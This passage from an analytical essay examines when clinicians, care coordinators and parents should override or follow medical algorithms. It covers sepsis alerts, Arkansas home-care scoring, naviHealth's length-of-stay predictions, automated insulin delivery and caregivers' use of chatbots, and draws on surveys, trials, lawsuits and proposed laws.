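Researchers at Columbia University built a system called CONCERN that uses such observations to predict deterioration. It tracks how often nurses check on a patient and what they write, including notes such as "seems off". Early results suggested that it warns of deterioration 5 to 26 hours before traditional methods. UCSF's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study* says that a randomised trial later found lower mortality and less sepsis. If nurses' worries predict trouble that well, a protocol that disregards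 their judgement ignores useful evidence. This only partly supports Beebe, because CONCERN shows that nurses are often right when they worry, while Beebe claimed that her *lack* of worry ruled out sepsis.

A binding protocol may also make nurses less observant, because a nurse who must draw blood regardless of what she finds has less reason to examine the patient first. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses in Michigan, told the *Journal* that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over what they see. Clinicians warned that nurses who face penalties for overriding the algorithm will rely on it even more.

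Requiring a doctor's approval is a compromise, similar to Kempt and Nagel's rule that a doctor who disagrees with an AI should get a second opinion. But it puts the nurse at a disadvantage, because she has to justify her view while the software's alert needs no justification. At a hospital where nurses phoned doctors about sepsis alerts, they gathered extra information "to arm ourselves for that phone call", according to a nurse quoted in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. Staff also made up explanations for the alerts. One nurse wrongly believed the system searched the records for keywords.

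If no doctor answers, the nurse should risk the mistake that is easier to undo. She can draw blood while she waits, because an unnecessary test does little harm. She should hold back fluids from a dialysis patient, because they are hard to remove. The protocol should treat these steps separately, because following the alert by default makes sense for drawing blood but is dangerous for giving a dialysis patient fluids.

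Nursing codes give nurses responsibilities that an employer's order does not remove. The American Nurses Association's code holds nurses accountable for their own practice, and its 2015 edition specified that this applies even when technology fails. The International Council of Nurses asks them to make sure AI keeps care centred on the person. The UK's code requires nurses to raise concerns without delay if they believe a patient is at risk.

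The American Nurses Association has since applied its principles to AI. *ANA Releases Landmark Consensus Report on Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice* (Pennic, 2026) reports the association's position that AI must support professional judgement, that nurses remain the final accountable decision-makers, and that automation bias is one of the main risks to patients. A panel of 12 experts reached a similar view after comparing AI with the association's 2025 code, according to the University of Minnesota's *AI needs a nurse*.

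These duties don't require a nurse to ignore a protocol whenever she disagrees with it. She could meet them by telling the doctor about the leukaemia and then drawing the blood. But she can't be the final decision-maker if she has to follow somebody else's rule. Beebe said she felt "moral distress" at knowing the right thing to do and being unable to do it. A hospital has to let nurses act on their judgement if it wants to hold them accountable for what happens after an alert. If it insists on obedience, it should accept responsibility for the order.

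### How free nurses are in practice

Becker's Hospital Review also reports a survey by the union National Nurses United, in which 24% of 1,042 registered nurses said AI had prompted them to make choices they thought were bad for patients. Of that 24%, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. The union has campaigned against the way hospitals use AI, and nurses with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

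In a more recent survey, Black Book Research polled 202 nurses in August 2026. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports that only 38% felt safe overriding AI. Even if Black Book had chosen the nurses at random, the true share could be anywhere from about 31% to 45%. Two other results may help explain why many feel unsafe: 57% had to write extra notes to explain exceptions, and 51% said their employer used data from AI systems in performance reviews or coaching.

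Nearly half of the nurses (49%) used workarounds to reduce the number of alerts, and a third were less willing to report a near miss. Nurses who use workarounds are in effect overriding the software without telling anyone. That is worse for patients than open disagreement, because the hospital can't find out when the alerts were wrong and when the nurses were.

In *AI Comes for Nursing*, a November report for the AI Now Institute, Wells and Park (2026) argue that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without telling them who is responsible for errors. Their evidence is detailed but narrow. According to El Financiero, they held focus groups with 16 registered nurses in six states and a workshop for about 60, all members of National Nurses United. Wells and Park acknowledge that they cannot tell how common the nurses' experiences are.

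Their main dispute over overriding software is about shift scheduling rather than patient care. A psychiatric nurse in Missouri told them that nobody at his workplace could change the shifts set by Timpani, the scheduling software of the hospital chain HCA Healthcare. HCA replied that nursing managers can change them when patients' needs require it, and that comments from "16 people affiliated with a union" are not a reasonable way to measure the software's effects. HCA is right that 16 people's comments cannot establish how often something happens, but they can show that a nurse may believe no override exists when the employer says one does. This also happened at UC Davis.

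Some nurses have sought protection through their contracts. In New York, a 41-day strike that began in January 2026 ended in a three-year contract with safeguards against AI. Thubron reports in *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* that a few months later, Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx laid off 12 nurses who had been justifying patients' care to insurers. The union said that software had replaced them, in breach of the contract. Montefiore called the union's claims inaccurate and said the software was a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork. Because the dispute is about who does the work, it will not settle whether a nurse in New York can safely overrule a sepsis alert.

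### The Right to Override Act

A bill in the US Congress would deal with Beebe's situation directly. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* (S. 2997) on 9 October 2025, and the Senate referred it to its health committee. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

| Section | What it would do |
|---|---|
| 3 | Covers licensed, registered or certified health workers, including home health aides, and staff who decide what insurers cover. "Override" means making a decision contrary to the software's output. |
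| 101 | Employers must let professionals override promptly when, in their own judgement, this is appropriate for the patient. Employers must also train them, take feedback, and set up a committee with at least as many non-managers as managers. They may not share data on an identifiable person's overrides, with exceptions for informing patients and for legal cases. |
| 102 | The Department of Health and Human Services investigates complaints about section 101 and can impose fines. |
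| 201 | Employers may not punish an override that complies with section 101, whether by dismissal, discipline, worse shifts or a lost promotion. |
| 202 | Employers may not retaliate against people who use these rights or report violations. |
| 203 | The Department of Labor can fine employers up to $76,987 for violating section 201 or 202, and up to $769,870 for repeat violations. Workers can also sue, and an employer cannot hold them to an earlier agreement to use arbitration. |
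| 301 | The government produces guidance for employers and professionals. |
| 302 | State attorneys general can sue employers. |
| 303 | Nothing in the Act protects a professional from a malpractice or negligence claim over an override. |
| 304 | State laws and union contracts stay in force. |

Sections 103 and 204 let the government write more detailed regulations.

Under this bill, UC Davis could not discipline Beebe for a proper override, even if the patient turned out to have sepsis, since the protection depends on her judgement at the time. It is less clear that she could skip the blood test without calling a doctor, because the right to override applies only within her "scope of practice", the tasks her licence allows her to perform or decide on. If a doctor's standing order requires the test, the hospital could say that cancelling it is the doctor's decision.

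The bill would also leave the nurse with a reason to follow the alert. If she overrides it and the patient dies, section 303 lets the family sue her for negligence, so she may still feel safer drawing the blood.

The bill's treatment of data is harder to defend. It allows hospitals to review how the software performs, but its ban on sharing data about individuals could stop a hospital from learning whose overrides turn out to be right, depending on how regulators define "sharing". A hospital needs to know this so that it can retrain a nurse who repeatedly dismisses correct alerts. Nurses have good reason to fear that managers will use override counts against them, so a better rule might let a clinical safety team see the data but keep it from those who decide on pay and discipline.

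### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU has a law on human oversight already, though its rules for medical devices will not apply until August 2028. Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. That will cover sepsis software if it counts as a medical device and needs an outside body's assessment before sale. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

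- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely

An alert that shows only the word "sepsis" might not meet the third requirement. The Article does not require a reason for each alert, but a nurse would struggle to interpret one correctly without knowing, for instance, that four in five are false.

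Article 14 mainly concerns how companies build the system. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but neither Article says these people must include the bedside nurse. A hospital could give the power to override to the doctor on call and still require nurses to start the protocol. Unlike the American bill, Article 14 does not prohibit an employer from disciplining someone who overrides an alert. A European nurse in Beebe's position would have to look for that protection in national employment law or her contract.

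## Algorithms that set hours of home care and length of nursing-home stay

Sepsis alerts can be wrong, but hospitals install them to help patients. Other systems recommend how much care a state or an insurer should pay for, and saving money may be part of their purpose. Nurses in Arkansas and care coordinators at a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, had to work with such recommendations.

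### How Arkansas scored disabled people

In Arkansas, Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, pays for help at home with tasks such as dressing and bathing. Until 2016, nurses decided how many hours each person got. The number of hours can determine whether someone lives independently. Dow (2026), who has cerebral palsy and lives in her own apartment, writes that being able to choose what she eats and when she rests is the difference between living and "just being taken care of".

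In 2016, the state began using a formula called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs). Nurses still visited and asked questions (about 280, according to the blog post *The People vs Artificial Intelligence*). The software used the answers to put each person into a group, which determined their hours of care. The nurses could not explain or change the result.

A Guardian article excerpted on Slashdot reports that a single point's difference in the answers, for a recent fever or an open pressure sore, could greatly change someone's hours. Patient Safety Learning's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* summarises the case of Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy whose hours fell by half although her needs had not changed. According to Tech Policy Press, nearly half of the people on the programme lost hours.

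Some of these cuts were mistakes. The Markup (2020) reports that the company setting up the software had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which reduced the hours of hundreds of people. Their lawyers discovered this only during a lawsuit. A nurse could see that a man with cerebral palsy needed help getting out of bed, but she no longer had the power to act on it.

### What the Arkansas courts decided

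Bradley Ledgerwood and six other recipients sued the state in January 2017, arguing that it had not given the public proper notice of the new method. They alleged that the formula had cut their hours by an average of 43%. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting their hours, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. The court agreed that the cuts would cause irreparable harm and that the recipients were likely to win, and held that they did not have to go through the state's own appeals first.

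In May 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the notice was inadequate and barred the state from using the formula until it properly adopted a rule (Associated Press, 2018). The state then adopted an emergency rule and kept using the formula. Griffen held the state in contempt, but the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reports that the state Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding by five votes to two because the emergency rule complied with his order.

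These rulings concerned how the state had introduced the formula. The judges did not find the formula inaccurate or bar states from using an algorithm to set hours, so a state that gives proper notice could lawfully adopt a bad formula. TechTonic Justice (2025), which gives the account of the recipients' lawyers, adds that the legislature later told the state to abandon the system.

The replacement also led to a lawsuit. According to the lawyers' account in *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, the new system classified 30% of people on the programme as ineligible for any care, and many lost their care before they could appeal. In 2023, the state agreed to pay $460,000 to settle a case about such cuts (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care*, 2023).

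### A predicted discharge date that became a target

After a stroke or a broken hip, older Americans often spend weeks in a nursing home for rehabilitation. Traditional Medicare, the public insurance for people over 65, can cover up to 100 days. More than half of these patients now have Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits and decide whether a patient still qualifies for them.

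NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, manages this care for several insurers. Its software, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with records of six million earlier patients to estimate how long the patient will stay. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* reports that patients and providers in several states noticed that insurers often stopped paying on the predicted date.

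Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, describe Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. The software predicted a stay of 16.6 days, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, when she could not dress herself or push a walker without help. A judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative".

Ross and Herman also obtained internal documents showing that naviHealth aimed in 2023 to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted days. Suppose a coordinator had 20 patients with a predicted stay of 15 days each. If the target applied to her total of 300 days, her patients could stay only three extra days between them, and one patient with an infection could use those up. Former employees said that people who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational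 therapist, said the company had fired her for missing her goals.

Several former employees thought the software was useful for understanding what a patient would need, but they objected to managers treating its estimates as deadlines.

### Allegations and findings in the Lokken lawsuit

In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth. One of the patients was Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. The families, and patients who later joined the suit, claim that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny care.

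UnitedHealth denies this. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), coordinators use the tool to prepare for discharge, for example by arranging home care, and to help schedule reviews of whether a patient still qualifies. UnitedHealth says coordinators can approve care, but only a doctor can refuse it, after an individual review under Medicare's criteria and without relying on nH Predict.

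| Claim | Who makes it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Stays had to be within 1% of the prediction | STAT, from internal documents | Reported, not ruled on in the lawsuit |
| Staff risked dismissal if they missed the target | Former employees | Reported, not ruled on in the lawsuit |
| UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after 2019 | A US Senate investigation | Finding, but it does not isolate the effect of the software |
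| About 90% of appealed denials were overturned, but only 0.2% of patients appealed | The lawsuit | Allegation |
| Doctors refused care without relying on nH Predict | UnitedHealth | Disputed |

The 90% figure is the share of appealed denials that were overturned, though many people quote it as the software's error rate. If 200 of 100,000 patients denied care appeal and 180 win, 180 denials were wrong. The other 99,800 could include many more errors or very few. We can't assume the same rate for them, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

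Walter's records are evidence against the company's account, because a naviHealth doctor cited the 16.6-day estimate when arguing that she no longer qualified. But this happened in 2019, before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, and Walter had a different insurer. Her case shows that a doctor could rely on the prediction, but not that UnitedHealth's doctors routinely did.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). Two contract claims survived, and they depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The patients could therefore win without showing that any prediction was wrong.

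The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about what it designed nH Predict to achieve, whether it meant the tool to replace doctors' decisions, and how it rewarded staff. UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the source code or the software's rules. The judge did not rule on whether the tool decided coverage. In September 2026, she allowed UnitedHealth to add a new defence. The case is due to be ready for trial in December 2027 under the timetable she set in May, but she has since asked both sides to propose extensions.

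### Accuracy at predicting the wrong thing

Beneficence is a reason to follow an accurate but opaque system only if the system is designed to promote the patient's good. A ranking of cancer treatments by survival is at least based on something most patients want, but nH Predict estimates how long similar patients stayed in a nursing home. Those patients may have left because they had recovered, because they wanted to go home, or because their insurer stopped paying. Predicting the length of stay more accurately would not solve this problem.

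A system's target can differ from patients' needs without anyone intending it. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied software that health systems used to select patients for extra help. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that the most expensive patients needed the most help. Its predictions were accurate, and it did not use race as an input. But the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software gave Black patients lower scores and, according to the Federation of American Scientists, systematically under-identified them for additional care.

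Suppose two women have the same illness and each needs care worth $10,000 a year. One gets all of it, but the other cannot take time off work for appointments and gets only $6,000 worth. Software that predicted cost perfectly would rank the first woman higher for extra help, although the second has more unmet need. Changing what the software predicts can fix this. When Obermeyer's team and the manufacturer combined cost with a measure of illness as the prediction target, most of the bias disappeared.

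If insurers act on a predicted length of stay, they can also make later predictions too short. Suppose half of a group of similar patients need 10 days and half need 22. The average is 16. If the insurer stops paying on day 16 and everyone still there goes home, the average stay falls to 13 days. Once the company adds these patients to its database, the software will predict 13 days for the next group and, if the insurer does the same again, 11.5 for the group after that. The software will seem to be getting more accurate because more patients leave on the predicted day. Nobody has shown that this happened at naviHealth, but Ross and Herman found no published study of the tool's performance that could rule it out.

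A recommendation meant to save money can still be good for patients. Nursing homes used to profit from keeping people too long, and most patients want to go home, where they are less likely to catch an infection. A coordinator who learns on the first day that a patient will probably leave in about 16 days can help by ordering a shower seat and asking the patient's daughter to take time off work. But to stop payment on day 17, the coordinator needs evidence that this particular patient no longer qualifies, which the estimate cannot provide because it is an average.

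The doctor and therapists at the nursing home should be even more careful. They should not record that their patient is ready to leave just because her insurer has decided not to pay, since that decision is not evidence that she has recovered.

### When there is not enough care for everyone

A state with a fixed budget cannot give everyone as many hours of care as would benefit them, so more for one person may mean less for another. A formula uses the same questions for everyone, whereas a nurse's decision may depend on which nurse visits or how well the person can describe their problems. During the Arkansas dispute, a federal official told the state that it could not return to nurses' discretion because the government would not approve "a subjective methodology", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

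This is a serious argument, and it means that the good of one patient cannot be the only consideration. A nurse may have to accept fewer hours than she thinks her patient needs, just as a surgeon is not allowed to move her own patient to the top of a transplant list. But if the nurse follows the formula for the sake of fairness, the formula has to be fair.

The Arkansas formula was uniform, but it left out facts that made some people's needs greater. Suppose 100 people share 3,000 hours of care a week, and the formula gives ten people with cerebral palsy 20 hours each when a correct one would give them 40. Even if the state gives those 200 hours to the other 90 people, each gains only about two hours, while the ten may be unable to get out of bed. The formula also treats people with nearly identical needs very differently when a one-point difference in score can reduce someone's care by many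 hours, which is what a uniform rule should prevent.

Arkansas could have taken a middle course between a rigid formula and unlimited discretion by using the score as a default, letting nurses depart from it for written reasons, and having a second nurse review those departures. This would have limited favouritism. It would also have revealed errors in the score, because if nurses kept adding hours for people with cerebral palsy, someone would soon have looked for the reason.

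A state that rations care must also be honest about it. If a woman needs 40 hours and the state can pay for only 28, it should tell her both numbers, so that she knows she may have to find other help and that voters could change the budget. Telling her that she needs only 28 hours would hide the shortage and make a political choice look like a medical fact.

The argument from scarcity is weaker for UnitedHealth, because Medicare has no fixed stock of nursing-home days to share out, and a patient who meets its criteria is entitled to coverage. UnitedHealth points out that Congress wanted Medicare Advantage to control costs. That is a good reason to refuse care that patients don't need, but it doesn't justify refusing days for which they qualify. The money saved may also go to shareholders instead of other patients.

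### What it takes to contest a decision

Someone who loses hours of care first has to know that an algorithm was involved. The Arkansas Department of Human Services acknowledges that the court faulted its notice for not mentioning the nature and significance of the change. Gloria Bent, whose husband was recovering from brain surgery, told STAT that naviHealth phoned with a discharge date but didn't explain how it had chosen that date.

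She also needs reasons specific enough to dispute, such as "we recorded that you can use the bathroom alone" rather than "your score is 14". When hospital staff asked insurers why they had refused care, some were told only that the information was "proprietary". UnitedHealth says that a Medicare patient gets a notice when coverage is ending, but gets a detailed explanation only if she appeals, so she has to decide whether to appeal before she sees it.

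Excerpts from The Verge's reporting, published by IHPI, a health policy institute at the University of Michigan, describe a disagreement over how much of the formula people must understand. Eppink, a lawyer who fought a similar system in Idaho, argues that a system does not work as it should if it is too complex to explain to the people it affects. Brant Fries, the Michigan professor who developed the method Arkansas used, finds that argument "really strange". But he sympathises with those who lost hours, and recommends that states exempt existing recipients or change their care gradually.

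Fries is right that a formula can be sound even if most people could not follow it. But Eppink's demand makes more sense for home-care hours than for a cancer scan, because no later test can show how many hours Tammy Dobbs should have had. The state has to defend its number with reasons, and people can check those only if they can see how their answers led to the number.

Someone must also have the power to change the decision. A hearing officer overturned the cut to Ledgerwood's hours, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*, but the state kept using the formula for everyone else. Individual appeals rarely expose an error like the one about cerebral palsy, because each person sees only their own result. People therefore need a way to challenge the formula itself, and independent experts need access to it.

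A successful appeal can come too late if care stops in the meantime. Dolores Millam, who had broken her leg, stayed in her nursing home after UnitedHealthcare stopped paying, and left with a bill of almost $40,000. A judge later ordered full payment, but many families could not have taken that risk. Bent won two appeals for her husband, but lost her appeal of a third denial that came a few days later. He went home with a fever, and doctors then treated him in hospital for bacterial meningitis.

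Even if a nurse or coordinator cannot change the hours or days the algorithm sets, she can check the recorded answers with the patient, write down where she disagrees, and explain how to appeal before the deadline. An employer that punishes her for doing so takes away one of the few safeguards the patient has.

### US rules for insurers

Since 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to apply traditional Medicare's coverage criteria and consider each patient's circumstances. Federal guidance allows insurers to use software to estimate a length of stay, but they can't end coverage based on that estimate alone. This is the right distinction, but it is hard to enforce when a doctor signs the refusal and says he relied on the patient's records.

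Some states have gone further. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, requires a doctor or another qualified professional to decide whether care is medically necessary, and bars AI from denying care as unnecessary. Such laws give Medicare Advantage patients little protection, because federal law overrides most state rules for those plans, as it overrode most of the Lokken claims.

Requiring a person to make the decision also protects patients only if that person has time to make it. NaviHealth has 122 doctors to review the cases of about 2,000 coordinators. When staff complained in 2021 that one doctor kept overturning their recommendations for more care, a supervisor replied that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing", according to messages STAT obtained. NaviHealth said it was unaware of such complaints and that it trains its doctors to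 read the whole file.

The government is now testing AI-assisted approvals in traditional Medicare too. Its WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) pilot runs in Washington, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Arizona for six years from January 2026. Doctors there must get approval for certain procedures from private companies that use AI. Clinicians are supposed to review every refusal, but the companies earn a share of the spending they prevent.

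The Seniors Deserve SMARTER Care Act, announced in *ICYMI* (2025) from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, would stop the WISeR pilot. It faces the same January 2027 deadline as the Right to Override Act. Traditional Medicare already handled nearly 400,000 prior-approval requests in 2023, for a limited set of services, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. The bill's sponsors therefore exaggerate when they say that WISeR brings prior approval to traditional Medicare "for the first time ever".

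Their objection to the payment method is much stronger. A company that earns more by refusing more requests has a reason to set its software to refuse borderline ones, and a doctor who receives a refusal cannot tell whether it reflects her patient's condition or the company's fee. Medicare could keep the pilot and remove much of this incentive by paying a flat fee and deducting money for every refusal that a patient overturns on appeal.

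## Parents who let a device dose insulin

The nurses in Arkansas and the coordinators at naviHealth dealt with algorithms at work. Relatives usually have no professional training, yet some rely on software more heavily than a nurse would. For example, a four-year-old girl with type 1 diabetes makes almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so she needs to be given it day and night. Too much can give her a seizure within hours, and too little can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Her parents use a device that calculates most of the doses and delivers them automatically, even while the whole family is asleep.

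### From a sensor reading to a dose

Doctors call this automated insulin delivery, or a hybrid closed loop. It is "hybrid" because the parents still have to enter her meals. The device repeats four steps:

1. A sensor under her skin measures her glucose every few minutes and sends the reading to a phone or to the pump.
2. Software forecasts her glucose over the next few hours from recent readings, the insulin still at work in her body, and any meal her parents have entered.
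3. The software calculates how much insulin would keep the forecast near a target, and the pump delivers it.
4. The next reading shows how far off the forecast was, and the software calculates again.

If a child's glucose is 140 mg/dL at 2 a.m. and has been falling by 10 every five minutes, it would reach 70, the usual limit for low glucose, in 35 minutes at that rate, so the software stops her insulin. If the next reading is 138, the fall has slowed and the pump can start again. Real forecasts are more complex than this straight-line estimate.

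According to the review *Closed-loop therapy*, CamAPS FX, an app for adults and very young children, starts from the user's weight and total daily insulin and then adapts to the user. Its glucose target is 104 mg/dL unless someone sets a different one between 80 and 200.

CamAPS FX uses model predictive control, in which equations describe how food and insulin change glucose. Like many of these algorithms, it is not a neural network, and an engineer who had the equations could follow them. The girl's parents can't, because they lack the training and the company keeps the algorithm secret. But they can see her glucose and insulin on a graph, so they know much more about the algorithm's results than about how it works.

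### How well the devices work in young children

*A Randomized Closed-loop Trial in Very Young Children with Type 1 Diabetes* (Ware, Allen and colleagues, 2022) tested CamAPS FX on 74 children aged 1 to 7 in Austria, Germany, Luxembourg and the UK. Each child was due to spend 16 weeks with automatic dosing on and 16 weeks with it off, using the same equipment, in random order. The main outcome was the share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

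| Share of time | Automatic dosing on | Automatic dosing off |
|---|---|---|
| In range, day and night | 71.6% | 62.9% |
| In range, midnight to 8 a.m. | 82.2% | 66.3% |
| In range, rest of the day | 66.2% | 61.1% |
| Below 70, midnight to 8 a.m. | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| Below 70, rest of the day | 5.7% | 4.3% |

The children spent about two more hours a day with their glucose in the target range. Overall, they spent about as much time with low glucose as before, but less of it was at night, when their parents were least likely to notice. The benefit was smaller during the day, probably because meals and play are hard to predict in small children.

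These families already used pumps, and their children's glucose was fairly well controlled from the start. Ware and colleagues also warn that people who join such trials tend to be highly motivated.

In a later American trial, Wadwa and colleagues (2023) tested a different system, Control-IQ, on 102 children aged 2 to 5. The review *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* reports that time in range rose from 56.7% to 69.3% with the device and from 54.9% to 55.9% with usual care. About a third of the children had been on injections, so some of the gain may have come from getting a pump. According to the journal AJMC, there were two cases of severe low glucose with the device and one without it. Twice as many children used the device as received usual care, so the rates were the same. One child with the device developed ketoacidosis.

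### Recalls in 2025 and 2026

Good trial results do not guarantee that every pump works. Manufacturers recalled or corrected several devices in these two years, and these were some of the faults:

| Device | Fault | Possible effect | Serious injuries reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omnipod 5 | Torn tubing inside the pod | Too little insulin | 476 |
| Several Omnipod models | Torn tubing just above the skin | Too little insulin | 24 |
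| Tandem Mobi | False alarms about a blockage | Insulin stops until the user responds | 1,248 |
| Tandem pumps with Control-IQ+ | Software misreads the glucose trend after a gap in sensor data | Too much or too little insulin | – |
| Tandem pumps with Control-IQ and a Dexcom G7 sensor | Unexpected automatic correction dose | Too much insulin | – |

The injury figures come from FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* notice of April 2026, Fierce Biotech's *Insulet issues voluntary correction for Omnipod devices in leaky insulin fault* and Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026). The companies had reported no deaths from these three faults. The figures are not limited to children. They also do not show how risky each device is, because that depends on how many people used it.

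itsrecalled, a site that copies FDA records, and *FDA recall Z-0232-2026* describe the last two faults, which were in the dosing software. But the faults with the most reported injuries were in the tubing and the blockage alarm. A parent who understood every equation in the algorithm would not have known that a tube had torn. She could have found out from her child's glucose readings from the sensor, which were still accurate.

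### When parents take over

Parents have to know when to stop relying on the device. *Parents' views about healthcare professionals having real‐time remote access* reports that staff in the European trial trained parents before each period, phoned or emailed them several times in the first week and then monthly, and ran a 24-hour helpline. Families made 178 unscheduled contacts during the periods of automatic dosing and 119 during the other periods, often because of equipment problems. The trial therefore did not test what happens when a clinic provides the device without a helpline.

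The instructions for taking over depend on the fault. For the Control-IQ+ defect, the instruction in an FDA record was to switch off the automatic dosing and let the pump deliver its programmed amounts. For another fault, which could stop a Mobi pump, the FDA told users to silence the alarm, switch to their backup method and check their glucose regularly. Both require preparation. A four-year-old grows quickly, so amounts that a clinic programmed a year earlier may be wrong when her parents need them.

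Many parents are cautious at first. Before using the system, people interviewed for *Participants' Experiences of, and Views About, Daytime Use* expected to override it if they had doubts. One parent pointed out that it was "delivering deadly insulin into my son, 24/7." Interviewees described a probationary period of several weeks in which they kept checking the graphs. They came to trust the system after seeing it respond to high and low glucose faster than they could. This is a sensible way to start, because it tests the device on their own child while they watch closely.

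The one case of severe low glucose in the trial by Ware and colleagues happened after parents lowered their child's night-time target to 80 mg/dL without asking the clinic. One night an alarm sounded every five minutes for three hours. The parents acknowledged the alarms but did not treat the low glucose, and the child had a seizure. The investigators concluded that the system had worked as intended.

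That is true of the algorithm and the alarm, but the app also let parents choose its lowest target for a very young child on their own. The child's glucose was below 70 for 15% of the time, three times the usual share in the trial, so a clinician regularly checking the data might have noticed a problem. The case also shows that a human override is not always safer, because this child would probably have been better off if the parents had not changed the target.

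### Taking away the reasons to follow

The girl's parents have good reasons to rely on the device without understanding its equations. It has one narrow task, which trials show it does well in children her age. The parents know the warning signs of a wrong dose, and they can discover the error within hours and usually correct it. Removing these conditions from the example one at a time shows what each contributes.

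Suppose the app also advised the parents whether to take their daughter to hospital when she is vomiting. The trials measured glucose control, so they provide no evidence about when a vomiting child needs a doctor. The parents might still follow the advice because the app has dosed her insulin well for a year.

Suppose nobody had tested the dosing algorithm. The parents would notice if her glucose fell dangerously low, but they could easily miss an algorithm that was merely worse than the alternatives. A difference of two hours a day in range is large in a trial, but at home, colds, birthday parties and growth spurts could hide it. The physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues saw the result of every treatment immediately and still misjudged a drug. It therefore takes a trial to show that the device is better than what the parents did before.

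The Control-IQ+ defect appeared after the pump had lost contact with the sensor, which shows what can happen without feedback. Some treatments never give quick feedback. If a device dosed a drug meant to prevent kidney damage 20 years later, the parents could not tell from daily readings whether it worked. They might still reasonably use it, but they would depend entirely on trials and on someone else monitoring the results.

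Feedback is also of little use if the parents can't correct the dose. Nobody can take insulin back out of a child, but sugar counteracts it while she can still swallow safely. What matters is whether

time to notice + time to act < time until serious harm.

In the seizure case, the alarms gave the parents three hours' warning, which was probably enough time to give the child sugar. A pump that delivered a whole day's insulin at once would leave much less time. Small doses make a single error easier to correct, which is one reason an unexpected correction dose is worrying.

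Finally, suppose the parents did not know the warning signs. Very young children often don't realise that their glucose is low, so an adult has to recognise it. *Benefits and Challenges of Current Closed-Loop Technologies in Children and Young People* notes that the other adults who look after children with diabetes often know very little about the condition. It also reports that parents were more willing to allow sleepovers once their child had a closed loop. If the girl stays with a grandmother who doesn't know what the alarm means, she is less safe, even though the device and the trial evidence for it are the same.

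### Asking a chatbot about a mother's tablets

A man might ask a general chatbot whether his mother can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. She takes a blood thinner and has weak kidneys, but he mentions neither. If the chatbot says yes, the tablets could cause bleeding or damage her kidneys. He has no sensor to warn him, so he may not find out for days or weeks, and he may not be able to undo the harm.

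For *Prevalence and predictors of artificial intelligence chatbots use for caregiving*, Monin, Angrisani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,300 Americans who looked after a relative or friend. Of the 487 who had used chatbots, 25% had used them for caregiving, or about 9% of everyone surveyed. Those with weaker internet skills or who felt unsure in their role were more likely to do so, so some who rely on chatbots may be among the least able to check the answers. Caregivers generally found chatbots useful, but that does not show the advice was right. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 people rated inaccurate AI answers about as highly as answers from doctors.

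A chatbot's advice also depends on what the user tells it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what to do. Three language models given the full descriptions named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. They were worse at this than people who used their normal methods, such as an internet search, and no better at deciding whether to seek care.

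The researchers read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 the first message left out important information. Even when the right condition appeared in a model's reply, people did not always include it in their answer. In one extreme case, two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One received advice from the model to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

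An insulin device measures glucose itself, so it depends less on what a parent thinks to tell it. The man would have to know that blood thinners and kidneys matter before he thought to mention them, and if he knew that, he might not need to ask.

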